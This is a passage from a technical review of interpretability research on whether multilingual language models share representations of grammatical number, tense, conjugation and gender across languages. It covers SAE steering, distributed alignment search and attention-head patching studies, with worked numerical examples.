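When the models could write any sentence, efficacy for tense reached 94% in Llama and 96% in Qwen. For aspect, such as the difference between "drove" and "was driving", it reached 66% in Llama and 51% in Qwen. The other two tasks were harder because the examples in the prompt called for a different form from the one the team was steering towards. Efficacy on those tasks ranged from 18%, for aspect in both models, to 73%, for tense in Qwen. All these figures come from the best of many combinations of layer and steering strength,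 so they show what steering can achieve after tuning.

The strength had to be tuned because the right value varied widely. Llama needed multipliers of 5 to 25 and Qwen needed 100 to 250, mostly because Qwen's activation vectors are longer. Later layers also needed larger multipliers than earlier ones.

Steering often changed the topic along with the tense. Without steering, Llama wrote about the sun setting over the ocean. When steered towards the present, it wrote a sentence beginning "I am a 25-year-old woman who has been a vegetarian". In the repetition task, steering "He has thought about this" towards the past produced "He had not thought about anything else", which has the right tense but a different meaning. The probes that Brinkmann and colleagues used to measure selectivity would probably not detect such changes in meaning.

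In a small follow-up with a few sentences, the team varied when they steered. Llama's task was to repeat "It is snowing", and they steered it towards the past:

- just before the verb: "It was snowing"
- at the verb: "It is snowing"
- at every step: "It was a day"

Klerings and colleagues conclude that steering works best just before the verb and that steering for longer can disrupt the sentence. Brinkmann and colleagues steered at every step, so some of their degenerate translations may come from the timing rather than a poor choice of feature.

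### Poor features or poor selection

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, found that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, which gave researchers reason to doubt SAE steering in general. One such baseline, the difference of means, takes the average activation of texts with a concept, subtracts the average activation of texts without it, and uses the result as the steering direction.

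Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that the problem was mainly how researchers choose features. They distinguish input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which make the model write something. Researchers usually choose a feature by reading the passages that activate it, which finds input features.

To find output features, Arad and colleagues list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. They then amplify the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and measure how much more likely these tokens become, which gives the feature's output score. In Google's Gemma 2 models, early layers contain mostly input features and late layers mostly output features, and few features are both.

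Steering with an input feature can make the model continue as if the word the feature detects had just appeared in the text. Amplifying a feature for "primary" made Gemma write "school school school". Feature 6824, in an early layer, shows the same effect for a grammatical word. Its top tokens include "have", "has" and "had", along with forms of "to have" in Dutch, Italian and Greek. Amplifying it produced "I believe the answer been found so far", which reads as though the model had already written "has".

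This matters for the translation experiment because Brinkmann and colleagues chose features by their activations, from a middle layer where Gemma's features tend to have low output scores. Other features might have worked for the concepts on which a single feature often failed. Later layers could also explain some of the successes. If steering with a feature that detects plural nouns makes the last token look like a plural noun, the later layers may supply the plural verb, even if the feature doesn't promote plural verbs itself.

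The next table compares methods on an AxBench test with 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-9B. The score combines how well the output expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows instructions, and higher is better.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned from examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
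| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as nearly threefold, which is true relative to the scores that *AxBench* reported. Selecting output features raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with their own rerun, which used differently sampled instructions. Filtering also made the test easier, because the benchmark pairs each concept with one SAE feature, so discarding a feature removes its concept from the average. The other methods had to steer towards every concept. The reply shows that many SAE features steer well and that researchers can identify them in advance, but not that an SAE has a good feature for every concept someone might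 want.

Newer results still favour simple directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark for steering the language Llama-3.1-8B writes in. The difference of means scored 84.5 in the residual stream and 42.3 when computed from SAE features. The two methods used different layers, so the use of an SAE may not explain the whole gap.

Languages can share a feature even if steering with it has only a weak effect. If a plural feature changes only half of the French translations and half of the Turkish ones, the two languages may share that feature fully, but the model could represent the rest of "plural" elsewhere, possibly in a separate place for each language. Comparing the feature with a direction computed from labelled plurals in both languages would help measure how much the feature leaves out.

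## Evidence from causal subspaces and attention heads

An SAE can reveal sharing only among the features in its dictionary, and one trained mostly on English text may exaggerate how much is shared. Several researchers have looked for shared grammar without an SAE. They used labelled minimal pairs to find the directions or attention heads that determine which verb or pronoun the model predicts, and measured the model's predictions in languages other than English.

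### An English direction that reverses Spanish verbs

Ferrando and Costa-jussà report in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* that a direction found with English sentences can reverse the number of Spanish verbs in Google's Gemma 2B. Their English sentences, from CausalGym, have a relative clause attached to the subject and continue with a form of "to be" or "to have". They built Spanish sentences on the same pattern, using GPT-4 to suggest nouns and verbs and keeping only single-token words.

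They first patched one component at a time to see which ones changed the choice of verb. In both languages, the subject's number reached the last token mainly through attention in layer 13, and much of the effect came from one head in that layer. They then computed the first principal component of this head's outputs for the English sentences, which is the direction along which the outputs vary most. Singular and plural subjects fell at opposite ends of it.

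Neurons in the following feed-forward blocks respond to this signal. The most influential one for English, neuron 2069, is positive after a plural subject and raises the scores of "are" and "were". After a singular subject it is negative and raises the scores of "is" and "has".

To test the direction on Spanish, they added a multiple of it to the head's output. This made the model prefer plural verbs after singular subjects. Subtracting the multiple after plural subjects made the model prefer singular verbs. In one published example, the ten most likely next words before steering included *era* ("was"), *es* ("is") and *fue* ("was"). Steering replaced these with *son* ("are") and *eran* ("were") but left most of the other words, such as *de* and *se*, on the list.

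The paper gives the sizes of these effects only in charts. The researchers tuned the steering strength and don't report a comparison with random directions. General damage to the model is still unlikely to explain the effects, because adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects. The result was weaker in Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, where the English direction reduced the preference for the correct Spanish verb but fully reversed it only after plural subjects. The researchers found a similar head in the larger Gemma 7B but don't report steering that model.

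English and Spanish share the number signal, but Gemma 2B uses partly different neurons to turn it into a word. When neuron 2069 has a negative activation, it promotes English singular verbs but also some plurals in other languages, such as Italian *sembrano* ("they seem"). Another neuron, in layer 17, activates only after plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English, including French *ont* ("they have"). Layer 17 also contributed more to the choice of verb in Spanish than in English.

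### How distributed alignment search works

A principal component matches the number direction only if number is what varies most in the head's outputs. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead searches for a direction that changes the model's prediction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) because earlier methods swapped whole neurons, which works badly when one neuron carries several kinds of information.

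DAS needs a base input, whose prediction the researcher wants to change, and a source input, which supplies the new value. Suppose the base is "The men near the cabinet" and the source is "The man near the cabinet". Let b and s be their activation vectors at the same layer and position, and let a be a direction of length 1. The one-dimensional swap is

b′ = b + (s·a − b·a)a

The dot products b·a and s·a are the components of the base and source vectors along a. The swap replaces the base's component with the source's and changes nothing perpendicular to a.

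In an invented example with two neurons, a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (7, 1) and s = (5, −10). A positive value along a means plural.

- b·a = 4.2 + 0.8 = 5
- s·a = 3 − 8 = −5
- b′ = (7, 1) − 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, −7)

The new vector has the source's value for number, −5. It keeps the base's value of 5, rather than the source's 10, along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), which might carry some other property of the noun. Replacing the second neuron alone would give (7, −10), which would move number only to −3.8 and change the other property from 5 to 11.6.

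To find a, DAS starts with a random direction, performs the swap on many minimal pairs, and adjusts a to make the source's word more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed. In *CausalGym*, Arora and colleagues score the result with a log odds-ratio:

score = log [ p(are) / p(is) before the swap × p(is) / p(are) after it ]

If "are" has a probability of 0.10 and "is" 0.01 before the swap, and "are" has 0.02 and "is" 0.08 after it, the score is log(10 × 4) = 3.7. This is how much m, the difference between the two log-probabilities in the patching examples, falls. A score of 0 means the swap did not change the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities.

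DAS can find directions that change a model's output even when the model has no relevant mechanism. Arora and colleagues showed this by replacing the correct words with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she", and training new directions to produce them. Across their English tasks, DAS scored an average of 10.7 in Pythia-1B, compared with 3.7 for the direction of a linear probe. After they subtracted the scores for the arbitrary words, the averages were 3.3 for DAS and 4.2 for the probe. DAS even found effects in a newly initialised, untrained model.

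A successful swap also doesn't establish what the direction represents. Geiger and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Using DAS, they found a part of the activations where every swap changed the answer as expected. Further analysis showed that this part held the identities of the two words rather than the entailment relation it had seemed to hold. The model could compute the relation from those identities later.

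### Transfer across fifteen languages

Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to train directions in one language, then applied them unchanged in others. They chose DAS over SAEs partly because SAE features differ between training runs. They tested two multilingual models, mGPT and Tiny Aya, and two sizes of Llama 3.2, which Meta trained on general web text. The table lists the three constructions they studied.

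| Construction | Languages | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | 12 | The man / The men near the cabinet → is / are | *L'uomo / Gli uomini vicino alla tavola* → *è / sono* |
| Pronoun gender | 13 | James / Mary lied because → he / she | *Mario / Maria rise perché* → *lui / lei* |
| Filler-gap | 7 | I know that / what she saw → the / full stop | *So che / cosa lei vide* → *il* / full stop |

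In the filler-gap sentences, "what" already stands for the thing she saw, so the sentence can end after "saw". After "that", the verb still needs an object, such as "the dog".

The 12 languages used to test number are all Indo-European, including English, Galician, Bulgarian and Farsi. They don't include Turkish, Hebrew or Arabic, which the SAE study included. The gender sentences include Chinese, Japanese and Korean but, like those in the steering experiment, test only pronouns for named people.

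The team trained a separate direction for each language at every layer and at three positions in the sentence. For number, these positions were the subject, the preposition and the second noun. They trained each direction for 100 steps of four minimal pairs and tested it on 100 new pairs. The models were at least 90% accurate on the task in 115 of 128 combinations of model, language and construction.

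The team used two main controls, on which a direction specific to number should have little effect:

- scoring the swap on unrelated words such as "dog" and "give" instead of "is" and "are"
- applying the number direction to the gender and filler-gap sentences

Directions transferred to other languages significantly better than to either control, in all four models and at every position. The place where the swap worked also shifted similarly across languages, from the start of the sentence in early layers to the last word before the prediction in late layers.

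This transfer partly answers the concern that DAS can fit anything. The English direction is trained without Bulgarian sentences, so it can't have been fitted to the Bulgarian verbs. A stricter control would train an English direction to produce "dog" and "give" and then test whether it produces the Bulgarian words for them. The team's random-word control instead only rescores directions trained on the correct words.

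### Typological distance as a predictor of transfer

The directions transferred better between languages with similar grammar. Boguraev and colleagues measured typological distance with lang2vec, a database of language properties such as word order, and included this distance in a regression that predicts the highest swap score across layers. The table gives the coefficient for distance at the three positions, in sentence order.

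| Construction | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | −0.58 | −0.56 | −0.43 |
| Pronoun gender | −0.46 | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| Filler-gap | −0.54 | −0.78 | −1.04 |

The team scaled distance by its standard deviation. For number, the score is about 0.43 to 0.58 lower for each additional standard deviation of distance between two languages. Because the score is a logarithm, the factor by which the swap shifts the odds between the two verbs is only 56–65% as large.

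All nine coefficients are statistically significant. The paper doesn't report whether the regression included scores for a direction tested in its own language. Those scores are usually the highest and have a distance of zero, so including them would make the effect of distance look stronger.

Language family was a less consistent predictor. At the preposition, number transferred significantly better within a family than to all languages in every model, but at the other two positions this held only in some models. For filler-gap sentences, the team found no difference. In the team's data, typological distance correlated with the share of related words and with token overlap, so the regression can't show that grammar itself drives the transfer. Some transfer between languages with different scripts exceeded the controls, so shared tokens can't explain all of the transfer.

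#### Counting languages instead of pairs

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) gives a reason for caution about distance. The study used the 1.7-billion-parameter version of XGLM and 17 languages, including Finnish, Basque, Turkish and Arabic. For each language, Rahbar trained a probe to tell correct from incorrect subject-verb agreement at the verb. Adding one language's probe direction to the activations for another strengthened the model's preference for the grammatical sentence by 2.85 more, in log-probability, than adding a random direction of the same size. This difference multiplies the odds by about 17. When the direction came from the same language, the advantage over a random direction was 6.21.

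The probes transferred less well to more distant languages, with a correlation of −0.66. But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five languages most distant from the rest, did no better than guessing even in their own language. Without these four languages, the correlation was −0.47. Removing them also narrows the range of distances, which by itself weakens a correlation, so Rahbar could not determine how much of the original trend came from the failed probes.

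Across the 272 ordered pairs of 17 languages, the steering advantage fell slightly with distance (correlation −0.22), but the significance of this trend depended on how Rahbar tested it. Treating the pairs as independent gave p = 0.0006. However, each language appears in 32 pairs, so a few unusual languages can produce a trend. When Rahbar shuffled the languages instead of the pairs, p rose to 0.155.

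The regression by Boguraev and colleagues handles part of this problem by allowing some languages to be better sources or targets than others. To get the regression to run, the team had to drop the terms that let the effect of distance vary between languages, so the p-values may be too small. The coefficients are negative at all nine positions, which favours a real effect, although the nine tests share models and many of the languages.

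The two results also concern different directions. Rahbar's direction separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, whether the subject is singular or plural, while the DAS direction changes singular to plural. The distance between languages could matter for one and not the other. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared 57 languages and found that more similar languages shared more neurons for agreement, but they selected those neurons by comparing grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, as Rahbar did.

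#### Model size and training text

Boguraev and colleagues expected smaller models to transfer better because they have less room for separate mechanisms, which is how Stańczak and colleagues had suggested explaining shared neurons. They found no significant overall effect of model size at any position, but testing four models isn't enough to rule one out, particularly since they come from three developers. Distance mattered slightly more in the larger models at two of the three positions for number.

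They also tested whether languages with more training text are better sources or targets of transfer. They could do this only for mGPT, using the number of documents per language in its main training collection. For grammatical number, the amount of training text had a correlation of 0.18 with transfer out of a language and 0.25 with transfer into it. Languages that were good sources also tended to be good targets (correlation 0.70). They call these languages hubs and found that hubs tend to be grammatically similar to many of the other languages.

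The evidence does not clearly favor either explanation. For number, a language's score as a hub correlated at 0.59 with its typological centrality and at 0.23 with its amount of training text. With only 12 languages, the 95% intervals are wide, from about 0.02 to 0.87 and from −0.40 to 0.71, and they overlap for most of their length. For gender, the correlation with training text was much higher, at 0.72. The team calls these results suggestive.

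### The word-translation explanation

The test sentences in different languages are close translations, so a shared direction might have little to do with grammar. If the model represents "are" and *sono* alike because they are translations of each other, a direction that makes "are" more likely could also make *sono* more likely. The model would then share representations of particular words but could still represent plural separately in each language.

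Multilingual models do store translations of this kind. In *It's not Greek to mBERT*, Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) prompted mBERT to fill in the translation of an English word in one of 11 other languages. Its first answer was correct 45% of the time, and the correct word was among its first ten answers 70% of the time. Shifting a word's vector from one language to another with simple linear operations gave the correct word first only 11% of the time, compared with 4% for a baseline. Most of the information was therefore not available in linear form, but the small part that was could still help DAS, whose directions are also linear.

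Boguraev and colleagues tested the directions on verbs that were not in the training pairs. A direction trained on "is" and "are" also affected "has" and "have", as well as *ha* and *hanno* in Italian and *može* and *mogat* ("can") in Bulgarian. For number, transfer to these new verbs was significantly above both controls in all four models. This is strong evidence against the explanation that the direction holds only the translations of "is" and "are".

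The new-verb test was less successful for filler-gap sentences. Transfer exceeded the control that used other constructions, but mostly did not exceed the one that used random words. The team attributes this to the small number of languages and to how it scaled the scores. It could not run the test for gender, because most languages have no second pair of pronouns to replace "he" and "she". Translation could therefore still explain the gender result, since the only words tested were translations of each other, such as "he" and *lui*.

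The new verbs follow the same nouns, so this test doesn't rule out a direction that depends on translations of "man" and "men". However, a single direction can encode only one scalar value, so it can't easily identify many different nouns. If it works for a varied set of subjects, it must capture something that separates their plurals from their singulars.

Their other, weaker argument is that transfer declines with typological distance, which they would not expect if the model shared only translations. But related languages have more words in common, and their translations may be easier for a model to align. The team also found that distance correlates with shared vocabulary, so the decline is compatible with either explanation.

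### Attention heads that conjugate verbs

Gidi and colleagues studied more languages but compared attention heads instead of directions. They tested six models from five families (BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) with prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he". They translated the prompt into each language and varied the pronoun's person or number.

Of the 29 languages in the analysis, 24, including Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Hindi, conjugate the verb for the tested pronouns. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish don't, and English has a separate ending only for the third-person singular ("speaks").

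The team patched one attention head at a time between prompts with different pronouns. For example, the Spanish verb *meter* ("to put") becomes *meto* after *yo* ("I") and *metes* after *tú* ("you"). The prompt ends in *met-*, and the model must predict the ending *-o* or *-es*. The table gives invented scores for the two endings, before the model converts them to probabilities.

| Run | Score for *-es* | Score for *-o* | Difference |
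|---|---|---|---|
| *tú* | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| *yo* | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| *yo*, with head A from *tú* | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| *yo*, with head B from *tú* | 6 | 11 | −5 |

Target-logit recovery is the rise in the score of the intended ending, *-es*, and is 2 for both heads. Minimal-pair recovery measures how much of the contrast between the endings returns. Like Solinsky and Pakhomov's measure of strength, it is 0 for no change and 1 for full recovery. It is (−3 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.2 for head A and 0 for head B, which raises both endings equally. Minimal-pair recovery therefore measures the choice of ending more directly, but it needs two different endings. The team therefore used target-logit recovery to compare conjugating languages with Chinese, where the verb stays the same.

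#### Similarity between languages

The team recorded each head's absolute effect in each language and correlated these values between languages within the same model. Under minimal-pair recovery, the average correlation among conjugating languages was 0.59, with a large standard deviation of 0.32. The correlation was highest, at 0.69, for changing "I" to "you". For changes in number between "he" and "they", it was 0.54 in one direction and 0.56 in the other.

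Similarity was positive across many pairs of languages, not just a few closely related ones. It was lower and more variable under target-logit recovery. Gidi and colleagues conclude that languages share more of the circuitry for choosing the ending than of the circuitry for predicting the whole form in context. Using absolute effects may raise the similarity somewhat, because a head counts as similar even if it promotes the correct ending in one language and opposes it in another.

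Conjugating languages were much less similar to the four languages without conjugation, and those four were not very similar to one another. English became more similar to the conjugating languages only when one of the two pronouns took a third-person singular verb, as in "I speak" and "he speaks". This happened in all six models, and the increase was largest in Gemma and BLOOM.

Because the language stays the same in the English result, its vocabulary and amount of training text can't explain the shift. But noise is a simpler explanation than a change of mechanism. When the verb is "speak" for both pronouns, patching has hardly anything to restore, so the recorded effects may be mostly noise, which would not correlate with the effects in Spanish. This could also explain the low similarity among Chinese and the Scandinavian languages.

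As in the DAS experiments, larger models did not consistently share more across languages. Similarity between languages in a small BLOOM model tended to increase during training, which fits the late rise in feature overlap that Bayazit and colleagues found in another BLOOM model.

#### What the shared heads attend to

The team measured how the 20 most influential heads distribute their attention across the prompt when the model predicts the ending. The pronoun received 0.29 of the attention in conjugating languages, under either recovery measure, compared with 0.18 in languages without conjugation. Because the pronoun determines the ending, this difference suggests that some of the heads carry information about person and number.

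For heads that were among the top 20 in both of two languages, the team also compared how the heads divide their attention between the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. The average similarity was about 0.93. This may not be unusually high, because a head's profile consists of only three numbers that add up to 1, and most of the attention goes to "everything else". Even the average profiles of conjugating and non-conjugating languages would have a similarity of 0.98 by cosine or 0.97 by correlation. A comparison with unimportant heads would help show whether 0.93 is unusual.

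#### Prompts and filters

The prompts resemble lines in a grammar book, and a model may complete a conjugation table differently from an ordinary sentence. The DAS study also used templates, though its sentences were more natural. Gidi and colleagues removed every prompt that the model got wrong, and Boguraev and colleagues did the same for their training pairs. The results of both studies therefore describe successful agreement and may not apply to languages in which a model often fails.

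Gidi and colleagues also kept only conjugated verbs whose two forms differed in the last token alone. *Meto* and *metes* passed this filter, but *conozco* ("I know") and *conoces* ("you know") did not, because the tokenizer divides them differently. This filter favours regular verbs with a clear ending. Together, the filters removed Irish, Welsh, Persian, Slovenian and Ukrainian from the analysis.

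### From shared heads to partly shared directions

As with shared neurons, two languages can use the same attention head but represent plural along different directions. Comparing the languages head by head would not reveal this difference, but testing the directions would, because a Spanish plural direction would fail to change the number of a Finnish verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested both the head and the direction, but only for English and Spanish. Boguraev and colleagues tested directions in more languages but did not link them to particular heads.

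These results support the SAE study. Both kinds of evidence show directions for number that work in more than one language, in Llama models trained mainly on English as well as in multilingual ones. The number direction from DAS had little effect on gender, much as steering one SAE feature seldom changed other grammatical values. The causal tests also show that such a direction can determine which verb the model predicts, which ablations measured on probes could not show. The SAE evidence for Turkish and Hebrew plurals still lacks such a test.

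Transfer also shows that sharing need not be all or nothing. Suppose that English and Spanish represent number along directions a and t, both of length 1, and that two Spanish sentences differ by an amount D along t. Swapping along the English direction then changes the Spanish value by

D × (a · t)²

If the directions are identical, a · t is 1 and the whole difference transfers. If a · t is 0.8, only 64% of it does, and if the directions are perpendicular, none of it does. An intermediate value could arise if each language's direction combines a shared component with a language-specific one. Imperfect training can also lower transfer, since a direction learned from a few hundred English pairs may include details that don't matter in Spanish.

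An SAE could represent two such directions with one feature for their common component and smaller features for what is specific to each language, or with a separate feature for each language. The number of shared features would differ, even though the model's representation of grammatical number would be the same.

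## Categories and values that stay language-specific

Languages sometimes don't share a feature because their grammars differ. English and Chinese can't share a feature for past-tense endings, because Chinese has none. Two languages can also divide a category into different values, or express the same value by different means.

| Difference between the languages | Example | What a model could still share |
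|---|---|---|
| Only one marks the category | English "walked", but Chinese *zǒu* for any time | the idea of past time |
| Both mark it, with different values | Arabic *kitābān* "two books" is dual, English "two books" is plural | the idea of more than one |
| Both mark the same value, by different means | English "bought", German *hat gekauft* | the value, until the model has to choose the words |

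Arabic has a singular (*kitāb* "book"), a dual (*kitābān* "two books"), and a plural for three or more (*kutub* "books"). A feature for "more than one" should be active on both *kitābān* and *kutub*, but a feature for the grammatical plural should be active only on *kutub*. These two features are hard to distinguish using English examples. Finnish case poses a similar problem. *Talossa* means "in the house" and *talosta* means "out of the house", so a feature for the ending *-ssa* might correspond to the English preposition "in" rather than to any English case.

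Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that Gemma 2B uses the same signal for the subject's number in English and Spanish, but partly different neurons in each language to choose the matching verb form.

### The English past tense in a bilingual model

*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studies tense in Qwen2-0.5B, a small Alibaba model with strong English and Chinese. The English prompts follow the pattern "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which should continue with "walked". The Chinese prompts have the same meaning, but the verb takes the same form both times. A model can therefore complete the Chinese sentence by copying the verb, but in English it also has to change the verb's form.

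The copying seems to be shared between English and Chinese. Three attention heads in layer 21 promote the right verb in both languages. Removing them lowered correct past-tense verbs in English by an average of 142 places in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and verbs in Chinese by 202.

The change of form depends on other components. The team removed the feed-forward blocks in the last few layers, with these results:

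| Measure | Intact model | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|
| English: past form more probable than present form | 97.4% | 47.4% |
| English: correct verb is the top prediction | 58.1% | 17.7% |
| Chinese: correct verb is the top prediction | 25.1% | 24.2% |

Choosing between the two English forms at random would give 50%, so without these blocks the model could no longer reliably pick the correct form. It still favored the right verb. In the published example, "visit", "visits" and Chinese words for "visit" moved up the list as "visited" moved down. The Chinese result is less informative than it looks, because the intact model was right for only about 16 of the 62 verbs.

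Two heads in layer 19 also seem specific to the English task. They promote "was", "were" and other past-tense verbs, and one of them is often active for the English prompts but rarely for the Chinese ones. Removing both heads hardly changed the rank of the correct past-tense verb but moved the present-tense verbs up by an average of 83 places, so the heads probably mainly suppress the wrong form.

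These heads also promote Chinese verbs followed by *le*, the marker for a completed event, so they may represent something that is also useful in Chinese, even though these prompts didn't require it. Zhang and colleagues measured only the verb, whose form can't change in Chinese. Any effect of past time might appear one token later, in the probability of *le*. The experiment is good evidence that the model needs components to produce English past forms that it doesn't need for Chinese, but it doesn't show whether the model represents past time separately for each language.

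For comparison, the team tested a task that works the same way in both languages. After "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". In BLOOM, attention-head activity on this task correlated at 0.72 between English and Chinese, but activity on this task and the past-tense task, both in English, correlated at only 0.48. The team also found nearly the same mechanism in two separate models, one trained on English and the other on Chinese, which shows that two languages can end up with the same procedure without sharing any part of a model.

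### Features for a whole language

Several teams have searched SAEs for features that belong to one language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used translations of the same sentences into ten languages and gave each feature a score for each language:

score = mean activation in that language − average of its mean activations in the other nine

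A feature can score high for one language even if it is also active in another. Suppose a feature has a mean activation of 9 in French and Spanish and 0 in the other eight languages. Its score for both French and Spanish is 9 − 9/9 = 8, close to the maximum of 9. Something like this happened in Gemma 2 2B, where the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features in six layers.

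To test the features, Deng and colleagues used directional ablation, which removes everything in the vector x that lies along the feature's direction d (of length 1):

x′ = x − (x · d)d

Directional ablation removes more than setting the activation to zero would. In the invented example from the first section, zeroing the plural feature subtracts 2 × v₁ from x, while directional ablation subtracts 2.36 × v₁, because the past-tense feature, the offset and the error term also point partly along v₁.

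Removing the top two features for a language made the models much worse at predicting text in that language and affected other languages far less. In some layers, removing both French features together harmed French more than the sum of removing each alone, which suggests that each can partly compensate for the loss of the other. *LangFIR* (2026) reports the same selective damage in Llama 3.1 8B, mostly in later layers. English was an exception, since removing its features changed almost nothing in most layers.

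These features respond to the language of the passage. When Deng and colleagues put Spanish words before a French or Korean noun, the Spanish features became more active on that noun and the features for the noun's own language became less active. A feature like this can be essential for predicting French without representing any French grammatical value.

#### Selecting features by how often they fire

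Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, selected features by frequency instead of strength. They used SAEs for the feed-forward outputs of Llama 3.2 1B and text in 15 languages. To count as specific to a language, a feature had to meet three conditions:

- It is active on more than 10% of the tokens in that language.
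- It is active in at least 98% of the example texts in that language.
- In every other language, it is active less than half as often.

540 of about two million features qualified. Most are in the middle and late layers, whereas features shared by nine or more languages are mostly in the early and middle layers. The team suggests that the model converts its input into a common form early and the result back into a particular language near the end.

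The third condition still allows a feature to be very active in other languages. A feature that is active on 40% of Turkish tokens and 15% of Spanish tokens counts as Turkish, even if its strongest activations are in Spanish. Similarly, feature 97688 in layer 10 is active mainly on Turkish text, but most strongly on verb endings in Romance languages. Feature 32154 in layer 8 counts as Japanese but is also very active on parts of Bulgarian words. Neither feature is a clear example of grammar that only one language uses.

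The language-specific features also don't all concern grammar. GPT-4.1 described the features based on the passages that activate them most. Many descriptions mention endings, particles or function words, and some Korean ones mention honorifics, which would be good candidates for grammar specific to a few languages. But one Portuguese feature responds to "Brazil", and two Korean features respond to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. The team didn't use minimal pairs to check whether any feature tracks a particular grammatical value.

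To suppress a language's features, Andrylie and colleagues subtracted 20% of each feature's highest activation at every token, including tokens where the feature was inactive. This made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on most others, though English was again an exception. Results on a two-option reading test were less consistent. Suppressing the Japanese features in all layers lowered accuracy in English from 81% to 52%, about chance, while suppressing the French features left accuracy in French unchanged at 65%. When the team suppressed features only in layers 3 to 13, accuracy mostly changed little.

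The number of language-specific features is also a poor measure of how much of a language's grammar is specific to it. The five main languages in the SAEs' training text, led by English with 74% of documents, have fewer of these features than the other ten. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that the English features are more fine-grained. Narrower features are active less often, so fewer of them would pass the frequency thresholds.

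Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, give another reason not to equate such features with the mechanism that selects a language. In Gemma 3 4B, they found a single direction that switches a translation's output to English, but no small set of SAE features reproduced its effect. Later layers had features that clearly distinguished related target languages, but changing them at the prompt's last token didn't change the output language.

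### Gender systems that don't match

Languages with grammatical gender differ in which genders they have and which nouns belong to each. *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Schröter and Basirat, 2025) compared seven languages in mBERT. The table shows the percentage of nouns with each gender in these languages' treebanks.

| Language | Masculine | Feminine | Neuter | Common |
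|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 67 | 33 | – | – |
| Beja (Sudan and neighbouring countries) | 75 | 25 | – | – |
| Italian | 55 | 45 | – | – |
| German | 37 | 41 | 22 | – |
| Greek | 19 | 52 | 29 | – |
| Russian | 45 | 35 | 20 | – |
| Danish | – | – | 31 | 69 |

The Danish common gender arose when masculine and feminine merged, so a "masculine" feature has no matching category among Danish nouns. Even the labels that languages share don't mean quite the same thing, because an Italian noun that isn't masculine is feminine, but a German one may be neuter.

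Schröter and Basirat trained a classifier on the nouns of one language and tested it on another. They measured how much it reduced the uncertainty about a noun's gender:

usable information = uncertainty without the classifier − the classifier's average error

The usable information a classifier provides is the uncertainty about a noun's gender minus the classifier's average error, with both expressed as entropies in bits. With 67% masculine and 33% feminine nouns, the uncertainty for Arabic is 0.91 bits. If a classifier trained on Italian had an average error of 0.6 bits on Arabic nouns, it would provide about 0.3 bits of usable information.

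Gender information transferred well between languages with similar sets of genders, and language family mattered less. This result is partly due to the measure. The Arabic training data contains no nouns labelled "common", so a classifier trained on it can't predict the gender of most Danish nouns. The team set negative and undefined results to zero, so a zero may reflect the labels rather than how mBERT represents Danish.

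### The gender of people and the gender of nouns

Schröter and Basirat also found that the part of gender related to meaning transfers better than the part related to word forms. In "Sarah laughed because she", the pronoun depends on a person's gender. The gender of most nouns that don't refer to people is largely arbitrary. For example, the word for "sun" is masculine in French (*le soleil*) and feminine in German (*die Sonne*). A shared "masculine" feature could therefore represent male people, masculine nouns, or some mixture of the two.

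#### Shared and separate directions for people

*Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) studies people's gender using short biographies in English, French and Spanish. Classifiers trained on mBERT's activations in one language worked nearly as well in the others. For example, a classifier trained on French correctly identified the person's gender in 98.1% of English biographies, compared with 99.3% for one trained on English.

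The team then tried to remove gender from the activations. They trained a classifier, removed the direction it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows how accurately a classifier could still identify gender afterwards.

| Language of the biographies | Before removal | After removing the same language's directions | After removing another language's directions |
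|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3% | 53.7% | 97.6–98.1% |
| French | 97.8% | 71.4% | 94.9–95.1% |
| Spanish | 85.7% | 72.5% | 82.6–82.8% |

Removing a language's own directions reduced accuracy to the level of always guessing the more common gender, while removing another language's directions had very little effect. Gonen and colleagues explain this by comparing the directions. The first three English directions resembled the first three French ones, with cosine similarities of 0.78, 0.60 and 0.45, compared with an average of 0.04 for all pairs. The later directions were specific to each language but still contained enough information to identify gender.

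Some of those later directions may reflect grammar, since French and Spanish biographies also mark a person's gender on adjectives and job titles. Brinkmann and colleagues found that probes failed after the shared SAE features were ablated, but a new probe might have recovered gender from language-specific directions, as happened in mBERT.

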